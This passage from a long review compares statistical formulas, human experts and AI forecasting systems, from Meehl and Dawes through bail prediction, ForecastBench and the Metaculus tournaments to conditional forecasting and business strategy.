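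For the second column of figures, researchers fitted a regression to each judge's own predictions to estimate how heavily the judge weighed each input. In every row, the regression's predictions were more accurate than the judge's. Kahneman and Klein think the only plausible explanation is that people are inconsistent. People often reach different conclusions when they see the same file twice, while the regression applies the judge's policy the same way every time.

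Inconsistency can make an expert's forecasts less accurate. Suppose that 100 defendants have identical files and that 30 of them will reoffend. The best forecast for each is 0.30, which gives a Brier score of 0.21 (lower is better). An expert who says 0.10 for half of them and 0.50 for the other half, depending on mood, gets the average right but scores 0.25, the same as answering 0.5 for everyone.

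Dawes and a colleague built formulas that fixed only the direction of each input (higher test scores count in a student's favour, for example) and drew the sizes of the weights at random, 10,000 times for each study. On average, these formulas predicted about as well as the models of the judges, or better. So the judges knew which facts mattered and in which direction, but their views on how much each one mattered added little or nothing to accuracy.

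Exact weights matter less than one might expect. If two inputs are unrelated to each other, a formula that counts the first double and a formula that counts the second double still produce scores that correlate at 0.80. Simply adding up several weak clues is also surprisingly powerful. If n inputs, all on a common scale, each correlate r with the outcome and ρ with one another, their sum correlates with the outcome at

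nr / √(n + n(n − 1)ρ)

Ten inputs that each have a correlation of 0.3 with the outcome, and of 0.2 with one another, have a combined correlation of 0.57 with it. Few people can keep ten such inputs in mind and weight each one properly.

Equal weights beat regression in three of the four rows because those studies were small, and coincidences distort weights fitted to few cases. Dawes puts the minimum for regression at 15 or 20 cases per input. The psychiatric study had 861 patients for 11 inputs, and its fitted weights predicted much better than equal weights. Banks now hold millions of records, so they have no reason to use equal weights.

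Experts can identify useful information even when they combine it poorly. In a 1972 study that Dawes describes, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded a set of features for each and then rated the overall severity. The ratings had almost no relationship to how long the patients lived, but a regression on the features that the same doctors had recorded did predict survival.

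The nearest thing to a business decision in Dawes's review is a 1976 study in which 43 bank loan officers tried to pick out the 30 firms, among 60, that would go bankrupt within three years. The officers chose which five financial ratios they wanted to see. On average they classified 74% of the firms correctly. Ranking the firms on a single ratio, assets to liabilities, got 80% right, and only nine officers did better. (Anyone who picks the best ratio after seeing the results flatters it, so the 80% deserves some caution. Regressions that other researchers tested on new cases got about 78%.)

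Recht argues that the formula wins partly because of how the test is set up. If we group people with identical files and score predictions on average, the best prediction for each group depends only on how often the outcome occurs in it. A formula estimates that rate, and an expert with the same file can at best match it. This explains why experts should not expect to win, but not why they lose by so much. It also assumes that the rates will hold, and Recht points out that some medical risk scores stay in use for decades although they become ineffective within a few years.

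### The broken leg

An expert may, however, know something that the formula leaves out. In Meehl's example, a Professor Glotz goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays, so the formula predicts that he will go this Friday. But he has just broken his leg, and anyone who knows this will rightly ignore the formula. A broken-leg case is one in which a rare, decisive fact outside the model's inputs makes its prediction wrong.

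Meehl accepted that experts can notice such facts. He also pointed out that we can record each time an expert says a case is different and check how often the expert is right. If the expert is right less often than the formula on those cases, we should ignore the expert's sense that a case is special, however strong it is.

In *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989), Dawes, David Faust and Meehl reviewed studies in which clinicians saw a formula's answer and could depart from it. They concluded that clinicians find too many exceptions to the formula and make more incorrect changes than correct ones.

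The professor example shows how this happens. Over 100 Fridays, the formula is right 90 times. Suppose an expert overrides it on the one Friday when the professor has a broken leg, and on five others when it is raining or he looks tired. The expert is right about the broken leg, but the professor still goes on four of the other five Fridays. The expert gains one correct prediction from the first override and loses a net three from the rest, ending with 88. A new fact justifies predicting that the professor will stay at home only if it multiplies the odds of his doing so by more than nine, as a broken leg does but rain doesn't.

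People also notice a formula's mistakes more easily than their own. Dawes reports that a veterans' hospital in Michigan stopped using the formula for telling psychosis from neurosis because it made obvious errors, although nobody had found a clinician who was more accurate.

Counting correct predictions also ignores how serious each error is. One can weight errors by their seriousness, but decisive exceptions are so rare that it could take decades to collect enough of them to judge an expert.

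### When to trust an expert's intuition

Some experts have remarkable judgement. The psychologist Gary Klein studied commanders of firefighting crews and found that they usually considered a single course of action, imagined how it would play out, and went ahead unless they spotted a problem. Other researchers studied nurses in newborn intensive care who could detect dangerous infections before blood tests came back positive. The nurses couldn't at first explain how they did this, but careful interviews identified the signs they were using, some of which weren't in the medical literature.

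As a young officer in the Israeli army, Daniel Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training and felt sure that he could tell who would do well. Reports from the training school showed that his assessments had almost no predictive value, but he remained confident in them.

Kahneman and Klein expected to disagree when they wrote together, but they mostly agreed. They concluded that intuition deserves trust when the environment is regular enough to contain reliable clues and the person has had the chance to learn them through long practice with prompt feedback. A person's confidence in an intuition is not a reliable guide to whether it deserves trust. Larrick and Feiler write in *Expertise in Decision Making* that this view is now close to a consensus, and that the question is now under what conditions expertise in decisions develops, rather than whether it exists.

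Some business decisions meet both conditions. A buyer for a chain of shops, for example, places thousands of orders and learns within weeks which ones sold. Most large strategic decisions do not meet them. In *Strategic decisions*, a McKinsey Quarterly interview with the two psychologists, Klein said that market entry, acquisitions and research investment don't take place in highly regular environments, though he thought there was enough structure for executives to listen to their intuitions. Kahneman was warier, worrying that executives can overlook whole aspects of a problem, such as a rival already ahead with the same product, and that companies tend to promote people whose gambles happened to succeed. A chief executive may make ten acquisitions in a career and wait five years to see how each turns out, by which time the economy has changed too. Decisions to go to war are rarer still.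 Military exercises provide practice and quick feedback, but the opponents are colleagues playing the enemy.

A regular environment helps formulas as well as experts, so the two conditions don't identify where experts beat formulas. The shop buyer's thousands of orders, for example, are also data for fitting a formula. Irregular environments don't favour experts either, because a formula can use a weak clue consistently, while people tend to use it erratically or miss it. Long-range political forecasting deals with an irregular environment, and the experts in Philip Tetlock's study of it did poorly.

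Experts have the best chance of beating a formula in regular environments whose clues nobody has recorded, such as those where firefighters and nurses work. This advantage may not last, since once researchers had identified the signs of infection, they taught them to new nurses, and a hospital could have put them into a formula too. The size of the advantage is also uncertain. Researchers in Klein's tradition usually identify experts by their reputation among colleagues and their past successes, so we don't know how a formula would have done on the same fires.

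### Bail, and the outcomes nobody sees

In many comparisons, a human decision determines which outcomes are recorded. Researchers now call this the selective labels problem. Dawes touched on it in 1979, when he noted that a university can check its predictions only for the students it admits.

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, compares a machine-learning model with judges making bail decisions in New York City. After an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant may go home until trial, and New York law required judges to consider only the risk that the defendant wouldn't return to court. The researchers trained the model to predict that risk from the current charge and the criminal record, using about 750,000 cases from 2008 to 2013. In their simulations, letting the model choose whom to jail would have cut failures to appear by up to 24.7%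 with the same number of people jailed, or cut the number jailed by up to 41.9% with no increase in failures to appear.

Those figures require a guess about whether the defendants whom judges jailed would have returned to court. Suppose 200 defendants have the same file. The judge releases the half who brought their families to court, and 10% of them fail to return. The model has no data on families, so it predicts a 10% risk for everyone with this file. If the court then released the other half, perhaps 30% would fail to return. The records make the judge look too strict because they don't show whose families came to court.

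The researchers avoided this problem by using the fact that some judges are more lenient than others and that cases reach them more or less at random. For example, a lenient judge might release 90 defendants in 100 and a stricter one 80. The model picks the ten riskiest of the lenient judge's 90 to jail, and the researchers compare the remaining 80 with the 80 the stricter judge released. Every outcome in this comparison is on record, so no one has to guess what a jailed person would have done. The model still did better than the judges. A second model, trained only to imitate the judges' decisions, also did better than they did, much as Dawes would have expected.

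This is probably the strongest evidence of its kind, because it concerns real decisions by experienced professionals who had more information than the model. However, it is a simulation, and no judge used the model. Judges may care about things besides whether a defendant returns to court, such as violence or whether the defendant will lose a job. The researchers checked several such concerns, including violent crime and racial disparities, and found that the model could improve on the judges' results for those too, but they could not check everything a judge might reasonably weigh.

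This problem is worse for companies and governments. A firm knows how its acquisitions turned out but not how the deals it rejected would have, so a model trained on its records learns only from deals its executives approved. The remedy worked for bail because similar cases were assigned at random to strict and lenient judges, but nobody assigns acquisitions to chief executives that way.

### Outcomes that no one predicted well

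Better methods and richer data don't always help much. In the Fragile Families Challenge, Matthew Salganik and colleagues invited researchers to predict six outcomes for children and their families when the children were 15, including school grades, eviction and whether a parent had lost a job. The data came from a study that had followed 4,242 families since the children were born, and included nearly 13,000 variables collected up to age nine. The organisers released the outcomes for half of the families and kept the rest for testing.

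*Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (2020) reports how well 160 teams predicted six life outcomes. On a scale where 0 is no better than predicting the average for everyone and 1 is perfect, the best entries scored about 0.2 for grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A simple regression using four inputs chosen by a social scientist did almost as well.

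The teams had about 2,000 families to learn from and six times as many variables, so a larger study might do better. But some of the difficulty probably lies in the outcomes. Ian Lundberg and colleagues later interviewed 40 of the families for *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* (2024), and concluded that we should expect unpredictability in many such tasks even with large datasets and complex algorithms. For example, data collected when a child is nine can't include a car accident at 13. The Challenge didn't include predictions of the same outcomes by social workers or teachers, so we can't learn from it whether they would have done better, though Burgess's and Dawes's results give little reason to expect that.

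Dawes had met the same issue in the 1970s. A formula's predictions correlated 0.4 with later faculty ratings, compared with 0.2 for the admissions committee's, but a dean dismissed the formula because "twice nothing is nothing". Dawes replied that the dean was assuming the rest of the variation in ratings could be predicted. When a formula and an expert both predict badly, it may be more practical to choose plans that don't depend much on the forecast.

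### Language models and old cases

Most of these comparisons predate LLMs, and their formulas could use only information that someone had coded as numbers. Meehl noted in 1986 that computers could barely recognise printed characters. Recht observes that an LLM can now process a detailed medical record without anyone coding it first. This removes much of the human work of selecting and coding information, which Dawes thought was the experts' real contribution.

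In *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (2025), Xiaoliang Luo and colleagues showed LLMs and 171 neuroscientists two versions of a published study's summary, one with its findings altered, and asked which was real. The experts were right 63% of the time and the LLMs 81%, even though the models were small by current standards. Meehl required both sides to have the same information, but the LLMs had learned from far more papers than a person can read. The task also supplied both possible answers, so it didn't test whether an LLM would have thought of the experiment.

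Recorded cases have a particular weakness as a test of LLMs, which may have been trained on the outcomes. Burgess's points total contained no information about what happened after a man's release, but an LLM's training text may well include the result of a 2015 merger. Telling the LLM to ignore the outcome does not reliably work. Luo and colleagues looked for signs that their models had memorised the studies and found none, but such checks can miss memorisation. Researchers can disguise the cases, at the risk of removing details that matter, or use only events from after the training cutoff.

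### Decisions with no comparison class

In 1942, before Meehl's book, the psychologist Gordon Allport objected to using group statistics to predict what an individual will do. If 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, he wrote, it doesn't follow that a particular delinquent from such a home has an 80% chance of reoffending. Allport argued that he either will or won't, for reasons in his own life. Ten years later, the epidemiologist Austin Bradford Hill gave the standard answer: if every patient is unique, a doctor's experience with earlier patients is as useless as the statistician's tables.

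Hill's answer works for parole and medicine, where there are plenty of similar cases and the only question is whether a formula or an expert uses them better. It is weaker under Knightian uncertainty, where there are too few similar cases to count, as when deciding whether to blockade a particular country. The 136 studies in Grove's meta-analysis therefore can't show that a formula would beat an expert on the blockade, or that the expert would judge it well.

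A simple formula can still help with a one-off decision by organising the judgements that go into it. In 1974 the Denver police wanted to replace their standard bullet with a hollow-point one that was better at stopping attackers. Civil liberties groups objected that it would cause worse injuries. Both sides brought in ballistics experts and argued for or against particular bullets. According to Dawes, the researchers Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman got the policymakers to say what they wanted from a bullet: stopping power, less serious injury and less danger to bystanders. Ballistics experts then rated each bullet on these three criteria. The policymakers couldn't agree on how much each criterion mattered, so the researchers weighted them equally. The highest-scoring bullet had more stopping power than the existing one and was less likely to injure, and the city council and all other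 parties accepted it.

No table of past cities and their bullets existed to train the formula on. The formula combined the policymakers' values with the experts' knowledge, openly enough for opponents to agree on the result. The equal weights may not have mattered much, since all but eight bullets were inferior to some other bullet, and any sensible weighting would have picked one of those eight.

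## Live tournaments: AI systems and skilled human forecasters

Open questions are the cleanest way to compare machine and human forecasters, because an LLM can't have been trained on the outcome of an event that hasn't happened yet. Metaculus (2026), a forecasting platform that runs contests on such questions, gives the same reason for using them. Both sides state their probabilities, and the organisers record them before the outcomes are known.

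### How answers leak into tests on past events

The alternative to a live tournament is a backtest, which tests a predictor on events whose outcomes are already known while withholding information from after the forecast date. Backtests are fast, since a developer can run a bot on a thousand old questions in an afternoon, change its instructions and run it again. But later information is hard to withhold. If the event happened before the model's training cutoff, the model may have learned the outcome in training. A search tool restricted to pages from before March may return a page that is misdated or has been updated since. Even a developer who prevents both leaks can overstate a bot's accuracy by trying fifty versions on the same questions and reporting only the best.

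*Simulated Ignorance Fails*, a study of LLM forecasting, found a 52% gap in Brier score between models told to ignore the outcome and models that had never seen it.

When two forecasters' scores are close, a small leak of answers can change which one scores better. An LLM system called AIA Forecaster scored 0.108 in a backtest, against 0.111 for the median superforecaster (lower is better). A system whose true score was 0.111 could reach 0.108 by learning the answers to 3% of its questions. The developers found leaked information in 1.65% of the search results, which may or may not explain the system's lead. They also ran the system on 64 live questions, where it did about as well as prediction-market prices, but they acknowledged that this was too few questions to tell which was better.

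In 2024 the Center for AI Safety announced a bot that scored 0.0934 on 177 past questions, against 0.0952 for the crowd of human forecasters on Metaculus (lower is better). Its developers had statistically recalibrated the bot's probabilities but not the crowd's, and before that the bot scored 0.0999. When the researcher Danny Halawi looked at a different set of questions, the bot's advantage did not hold.

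Live tests have drawbacks too. Organisers have to wait for outcomes, so they favour questions that settle within months, and they can ask only as many as people have time to answer. Forecasters can often see what others think while a question is open, which makes it harder to tell how much they have added themselves.

### The human standard

In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock showed that expert judgement can be a low standard for a model to match. Over about twenty years, he collected forecasts from 284 people who made their living by commenting or advising on politics and economics. A typical question had three possible outcomes, such as an increase, a decrease or no change. On average, the experts did little better than if they had given each outcome the same probability, and worse than simple rules that assumed recent trends would continue.

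Tetlock and Barbara Mellers then looked for people who could do better. From 2011 to 2015, thousands of volunteers in their Good Judgment Project forecast world events in a tournament run by a research agency of the US intelligence services. The project won, and it called the most accurate 2% or so of its volunteers superforecasters. According to a 2015 study by Mellers and colleagues, described in Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, superforecasters could tell events that would happen from those that wouldn't as reliably 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead.

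"Expert" can therefore mean someone who knows a subject or someone who forecasts well, and these are often different people. The tournaments below compare machines with skilled forecasters, which is the harder test. Few generals or chief executives have a documented forecasting record, so a machine that came close to the superforecasters might still forecast better than the people who usually make strategic decisions.

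### ForecastBench and the claim of parity

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, an ongoing test of AI forecasters. Each round has 500 questions. Half are dataset questions, which software generates from regularly updated records such as share prices, economic statistics and counts of armed clashes. The other half are market questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. These come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, where people have already given each event a probability.

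Thirty-nine superforecasters answered one set of questions in July 2024, and AI systems have answered later sets, so the institute adjusts scores for difficulty. On a market question, it measures difficulty by the squared error of the market price on the day forecasts were due, and subtracts this from the forecaster's own squared error. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis, recomputes the scores from the published data. On the 57 market questions with known outcomes, the superforecasters' median forecast had a Brier score of 0.0830 and the market had 0.1003, which gives the superforecasters an adjusted score of −0.0173. A system from the British start-up Cassi scored −0.0220 on other questions, so it ranks higher.

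This comparison is fair only if beating the market by a given amount is equally hard on every set of questions. Dominus found that it isn't, because the average forecaster does best relative to the market on questions where the market price is near 50%. The humans' questions could have included a larger share of these, but correcting for the mix changes the superforecasters' score only from −0.0173 to −0.0179.

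In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters overall. The p-value for Cassi was 0.41, which means that if the two were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least as large in that direction about 41% of the time. The p-values for the others were between 0.14 and 0.16. AI systems had matched the superforecasters on dataset questions in May, and 17 submissions now ranked above them on an early leaderboard that counts only those questions. On market questions, Cassi's system was the first named entry to rank above the superforecasters. The institute thought this more significant because market questions often require judgement about one-off events, whereas forecasters can do well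 on dataset questions by looking up records and working out base rates.

The sample of humans here is small, and a small sample can produce a high p-value even when two forecasters differ, so a high p-value is weak evidence that they are equal. The 95% confidence interval for the superforecasters' −0.0173 runs from −0.0354 to −0.0016, so their true advantage over the market could be twice the estimate or almost nothing. The institute also cautioned that its human forecasts date from 2024, that extrapolating from them becomes less reliable over time, and that the intervals overlap so much that the results fit parity better than an AI lead.

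### Objections to the human baseline

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputed the claim a week later. The company grew out of Tetlock and Mellers's project and sells superforecasters' forecasts, so it has money at stake, but several of its objections are sound.

One criticism is that AI systems keep improving while the human scores have not been updated since July 2024. Human skill has probably not changed much in two years, but any error in the difficulty adjustment affects the whole comparison, and more AI data will not remove it. The institute planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026, which would update the human baseline.

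Good Judgment also objected that the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts. Its clients pay for teams who argue with each other and revise their forecasts as news comes in, and the original project's randomised trials found that teams beat individuals. The benchmark therefore probably understates what superforecasters can do. But it uses the median of 39 people's forecasts, which already cancels many individual mistakes, so nobody knows how much discussion would have added.

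The company's third complaint was that some of the market questions, such as whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo, are easy to research from sports records and don't resemble the problems its clients bring. According to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, superforecasters had warned that the many data-heavy questions made an early AI win more likely.

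### How much of the score comes from the market price

On market questions, ForecastBench's prompts include the market price from ten days before the forecast is due. Good Judgment pointed to an earlier finding by the institute that forecasts from OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown. A system could achieve this by making only small changes to the price, such as answering 37% when shown 36%.

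Dominus therefore tested how many entries do better than the market. Of the 527 with enough resolved questions, 442 did significantly worse. None did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests. Without that correction, a forecaster only as good as the market has about a 2.5% chance of appearing significantly better, so about 13 of 527 such forecasters would appear better by chance.

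Only Cassi's system and the superforecaster median passed the test without the allowance, with p-values of 0.004 and 0.017. Dominus thinks the allowance shouldn't apply to these two, since other people had singled them out weeks earlier. That is reasonable for the superforecasters, who were the benchmark from the start, but less convincing for Cassi's system, which the institute singled out because it topped the same leaderboard.

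The article describes the 442 as doing worse than the price they were shown, but the score in fact compares them with the price on the due date. That price is ten days newer and more accurate, and no prompt contained it. Dominus gives the figures for the older price separately, using the institute's index, on which 100 is perfect and answering 50% to everything earns about 50:

| Forecaster | Index on market questions, August 2026 |
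|---|---|
| ForecastBench's baseline models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Copying the price in the prompt | 70.9 |
| The market price on the due date | 72.3 |
| Superforecaster median | 75.6 |
| Cassi's system | 76.6 |

Of the 273 leaderboard entries, 204 did no better than someone who copied the price in the prompt. The baseline models would have done better by copying that price exactly. When the prompt didn't include the price, they were barely better than a coin toss, although they also lacked the search tools that competing systems can use.

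The superforecasters saw the market prices too, and some mentioned them in their reasoning. So on half of ForecastBench, parity means being equally good at improving on a price that thousands of traders have already set. This skill is often useful, since anyone deciding how to respond to an election can look up the odds. But there is no market price for whether a particular supplier will go bankrupt or a particular general will defect, and the scores both sides earned when they could see a price don't show how well they would forecast those questions.

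Comparing the index across dates also needs care, because harder questions lower everyone's figure. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* (2026) reported in April that superforecasters led the best AI on market questions by 80.3 to 75.8. By August the superforecasters' index had fallen to 75.6 because the newer questions were harder, although their forecasts were the same ones from 2024. AI systems still improved relative to the market price on the due date. The best AI was just below the index for that price in April, and by August Cassi's system was more than four points above it.

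Good Judgment prefers a test by the *Financial Times*, which compared an AI system, the market and superforecasters on US interest-rate decisions since November 2024. The AI did about as well as the market, and its explanations showed that it relied heavily on market prices. According to Good Judgment, the superforecasters beat both. Before the September 2025 cut, for example, they kept their forecast of a cut at 100% while the market was in the low 90s. The AI's forecasts were backtested, with controls for leakage. At eight meetings a year, the test covers only about a dozen decisions. Good Judgment concludes that an AI that relies on market trackers must move whenever the market does. An AI's forecasts need not follow the market's, though. The start-up FutureSearch bets against a prediction market when its AI disagrees with the price. Hindustan Times reports that its $100,000 portfolio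 had gained 6% since June, but a few months' profit could easily be luck.

### Professionals against bots on Metaculus

Metaculus avoids the two largest problems with ForecastBench. Its professionals and bots answer the same questions at the same time, and the bots can't see the professionals' forecasts. In the spring 2026 contest, Metaculus compared ten professionals with the best ten of 173 bots on 99 questions. The questions included how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter and whether OpenAI would file to go public by mid-March. Metaculus picked the ten bots by their results on a separate set of questions, so lucky answers on the 99 couldn't get a bot onto the team. It then combined each team's forecasts, taking the median on yes-or-no questions.

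The head-to-head score compares the probabilities that the two teams gave to what actually happened. If the bots gave it probability b and the humans h, the bots' score on a yes-or-no question is

100 × ln(b / h)

Zero means that the teams did equally well, and a negative score means that the humans did better. These are the averages for each season:

| Season | Bot team's score | 95% confidence interval |
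|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.5 to 6 (estimated from the p-value) |

If the professionals gave 60% to the outcome that occurred, a score of −20 means the bots gave it 49%, and a score of −0.26 means they gave it 59.8%. The bots made no clear progress over the first four seasons, then nearly closed the gap in less than a year.

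*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives a p-value of 0.935 for the summer gap. A difference that small could easily be chance, but the wide interval means either team could still be several points better. The change from spring to summer could also easily be chance, so the last two rows don't establish steady progress towards an AI lead.

One bad forecast can change these averages a lot. If the bots give an event a 1% chance, the humans give it 10%, and it happens, the bots lose 230 points on that question. This lowers their average over 99 questions by 2.3 points, more than the whole gap in spring. The professionals did better on 64% of the spring questions, but the bots tended to win by larger margins when they won.

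The individual rankings look much better for the humans. In spring, nine of the ten professionals finished above every bot. In summer, four did, and professionals took six of the top ten places. Metaculus considers the team comparison more rigorous because luck is more likely to misplace someone when there are many individuals to rank.

Two things help explain why the teams were so close when most of the individual humans were ahead. First, the ranking adds up scores, so forecasters lose points by missing questions. A bot called Preseen-Chestnut had the fifth-highest average in spring but came fifteenth because it answered only 71 of the 99 questions. Second, bots seem to do better when combined. The best bot alone scored −4.51 against the professional team, while teams of two to ten bots scored about −2 in the same analysis. Combining bots works only if they are good. In summer, the combined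 forecast of all 274 bots scored −12.08.

In practice, a government or company may be choosing between a combined machine forecast and whichever human forecasters it can get. According to Hindustan Times, a superforecaster forecast can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, whereas FutureSearch needs ten minutes and a few dollars. If both were equally accurate, an organisation could use the time and money saved to get forecasts on twenty options instead of one.

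### Why an AI could win the Metaculus Cup

On 5 September 2026, an AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time. Other AIs came second and fifth, and humans came third and fourth. A bot from the start-up Preseen had come third in the spring cup, behind two humans, and a year earlier Metaculus's own simple bot had come 37th of 551 entrants. The winner's developer, Jeffrey Liang, told Hindustan Times that he had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. His system beat four start-ups that had raised more than $15m between them.

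The cup result is consistent with the narrow human lead in the team comparison because the contests measure different things. Anyone can enter the cup, so its entrants aren't necessarily the world's best forecasters. The cup also gives the most points to forecasts that are closest to the truth for longest. This gives bots an advantage because they can check the news on every question every day for four months, which most people with jobs can't do. The comparison between professionals and bots scores each forecast at a single moment, which removes much of this advantage.

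Luck also matters more in the cup, which has about fifty questions, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. The winner among hundreds of entrants is usually both skilled and lucky. If fifty entrants were equally skilled and ten of them were bots, a bot would win one cup in five. First, second and fifth places are harder to attribute to luck, but they are still weak evidence of whether the average good bot beats the average good human. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines*, a post by a forecaster who works with Preseen, treats such results as closer to exhibition matches than strict head-to-head tests. The forecaster nonetheless thinks that AI forecasters are now close to human performance, but wrote a year earlier that they couldn't compete.

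The same post explains the change by arguing that an AI's judgement is generally worse than a person's, but that judgement matters less in forecasting than its author used to think. People often fall back on judgement because a proper analysis would take too long. Preseen's bot can do in half an hour what would take a human forecaster a week. For one cup question it read election results in Amharic from Ethiopian government documents, and for another it followed Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travel plans. AI forecasters sometimes miss connections or misapply the rules of probability, but the post notes that human forecasters do too.

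If this is right, AI systems have caught up mainly through research, and they should do best where the relevant facts are public and scattered. Their advantage should shrink where the facts are few or can only be learned in private meetings. The comparison is also less clear-cut than it looks from the scores, because top human forecasters already use AI for their own research, which may partly explain a human win in 2026.

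### Conditional and causal questions

Tournaments mostly ask whether something will happen. A strategist choosing between options needs to know what will happen if they take each one, and the evidence for parity doesn't cover such conditional questions. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, based on conversations with experts at the Forecasting Research Institute, reports that about a year earlier the institute tested AI systems on conditional questions. The systems did significantly worse than on ordinary questions, apparently because they didn't fully understand what the conditional ones meant. The experts thought the systems were still behind top superforecasters on conditional questions but expected gradual improvement, and they were preparing a new test.

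This is a second-hand account of old models, so it gives little evidence of how large the gap is now. Cassi disputes that there is a problem. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 461*, the company says it is confident in its conditional forecasts and already sells them to institutions. This is a company's claim about its own product, so it needs an independent test.

Such tests are slow because a conditional question can be scored only if its condition comes true. If each condition has a 20% chance, an organiser needs about 500 questions to get 100 scores. The organiser also learns nothing about options that nobody chose, which are often the ones a strategist most wants to know about.

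Even an accurate conditional forecast can mislead someone choosing a policy. Suppose a country faces a serious threat 30% of the time. Its government raises defence spending 70% of the time when there is a threat and 40% of the time when there isn't. War follows in 20% of threatened periods and 5% of others, whatever the government spends. A perfect forecaster would put the chance of war at 11% if spending rises and 8% if it doesn't. Those forecasts are correct and would receive the best possible Brier score. But a minister who concluded from them that higher spending causes war would be wrong, because spending has no effect on the risk of war in this example.

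The minister needs a causal forecast, which estimates what would happen if the government raised spending for reasons unrelated to the threat. No tournament can score this directly for a single decision, because the country adopts only one budget and nobody can observe what would have happened under another. Organisers could instead ask forecasters to predict the results of randomised experiments before anyone runs them. This would test causal forecasting fairly well for prices, advertisements and medical treatments, but not for wars.

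### Long-range questions

Most of the questions in these contests also settle within months, while a decision to build a submarine fleet or enter a new country depends on what happens over ten or twenty years. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the AI start-up Mantic, told Hindustan Times that human judgement still has an edge over periods of years, though he added that good AI forecasters haven't existed for long enough to test this rigorously. The record of Tetlock's experts gives little reason to assume that the human edge is large. By the time a ten-year question settles, the model that answered it will be long out of date, so the result will be less informative about the models then in use.

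Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists who monitor American democracy, has started recording forecasts for a small set of political events. Its *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) lists probabilities from experts, the Metaculus community and three AI companies side by side. The experts forecast only six of the events, and the groups forecast on different dates, so a useful comparison will take many more rounds.

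### Forecasts of AI progress

Skilled forecasters usually start from a base rate and adjust it cautiously. This works well when the world changes slowly, but it worked badly for AI progress. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which participants estimated the chance that an AI would perform at gold-medal level by 2025 in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. Superforecasters gave this a 2.3% chance and domain experts 8.6%. In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reported gold-medal scores.

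The low estimates were understandable, since no AI in 2022 came close to solving such problems, and few fields go from that to a gold medal in three years. One surprise also doesn't prove that anyone forecasts badly, because events with a 2.3% chance should happen about once in 43 times.

Simple trend lines also underestimated how quickly AI forecasting would improve. In October 2025, the institute extended the trend in ForecastBench scores and projected that LLMs would match superforecasters in November 2026. It reported likely parity in July 2026, four months earlier than projected. This was a small miss, well within the extrapolation's wide margin of error, which ran from December 2025 to January 2028. In February 2026, Metaculus projected that AI models with a standard prompt would overtake its professionals by mid-2027. That may yet prove right for those models, but the team of specialised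 bots was already within the margin of error that spring, so mid-2027 was more than a year too late as an estimate of when machines would first draw level.

LLMs may make the same mistake, because most of their information about what AI can do predates their training cutoff. Metaculus also instructs its own bots, in their standard prompt, to lean towards the status quo because "the world changes slowly most of the time". That is good advice for most questions about treaties and elections. A search tool can correct a model's information about the present, but the instruction still biases its forecast towards no change.

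The domain experts were also badly wrong about the olympiad, but their knowledge of the field brought them closer than the superforecasters' general skill did. The difference could have changed a decision. Suppose a ministry in 2022 was deciding whether to prepare for rapid AI progress, and being caught unprepared would have been 19 times as bad as preparing unnecessarily. Preparing would then have been worthwhile at any probability above 5%. The ministry would have prepared if it had relied on the experts' forecast of 8.6%, but waited if it had relied on the superforecasters' 2.3%.

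## Business strategy: the theory-building argument and the tests of it

In a forecasting tournament, everyone answers the same questions about outcomes that someone else has listed. Some management scholars think the best business strategists instead come to believe in an opportunity that the evidence doesn't yet support, and then set about producing the evidence. In *Theory Is All You Need*, Felin and Holweg use this idea to dispute the claim that AI will replace human decision-makers under uncertainty. The people they argue against include Daniel Kahneman, who said in 2018 that algorithms should replace humans whenever possible.

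### Believing what the data don't support

Felin and Holweg begin by comparing how people and machines learn language. They estimate that an LLM of early 2024 learned from about 13 trillion words, which a person would need more than 164,000 years to read. A child learns to talk while hearing only roughly 36.5 million words in its first five years. The LLM learns which words tend to appear together, and it writes by predicting the next one. Felin and Holweg conclude that AI is "largely backward-looking and imitative", while people can reason about causes and test their reasoning with experiments.

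Felin and Holweg's main example is powered flight. In 1900 the record was discouraging. Lord Kelvin, one of the most respected physicists of the time, had said he had no faith in any air travel except ballooning, and the best-known glider pilot, Otto Lilienthal, had died in a crash. Anyone who still believed powered flight was possible was going beyond what the data supported. Felin and Holweg call this kind of gap between data and belief "data-belief asymmetry".

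The Wright brothers believed that a machine heavier than air could carry a person, and they worked out what would have to be true for that to happen. The wings had to produce enough lift, the engine had to supply enough thrust, and the pilot had to be able to keep the machine balanced. Breaking the problem down this way helped them see which facts were missing. When their 1901 glider produced much less lift than published tables predicted, they built a wind tunnel and tested up to 200 model wings. They used the results to design their 1902 glider, and they flew a powered aircraft in December 1903.

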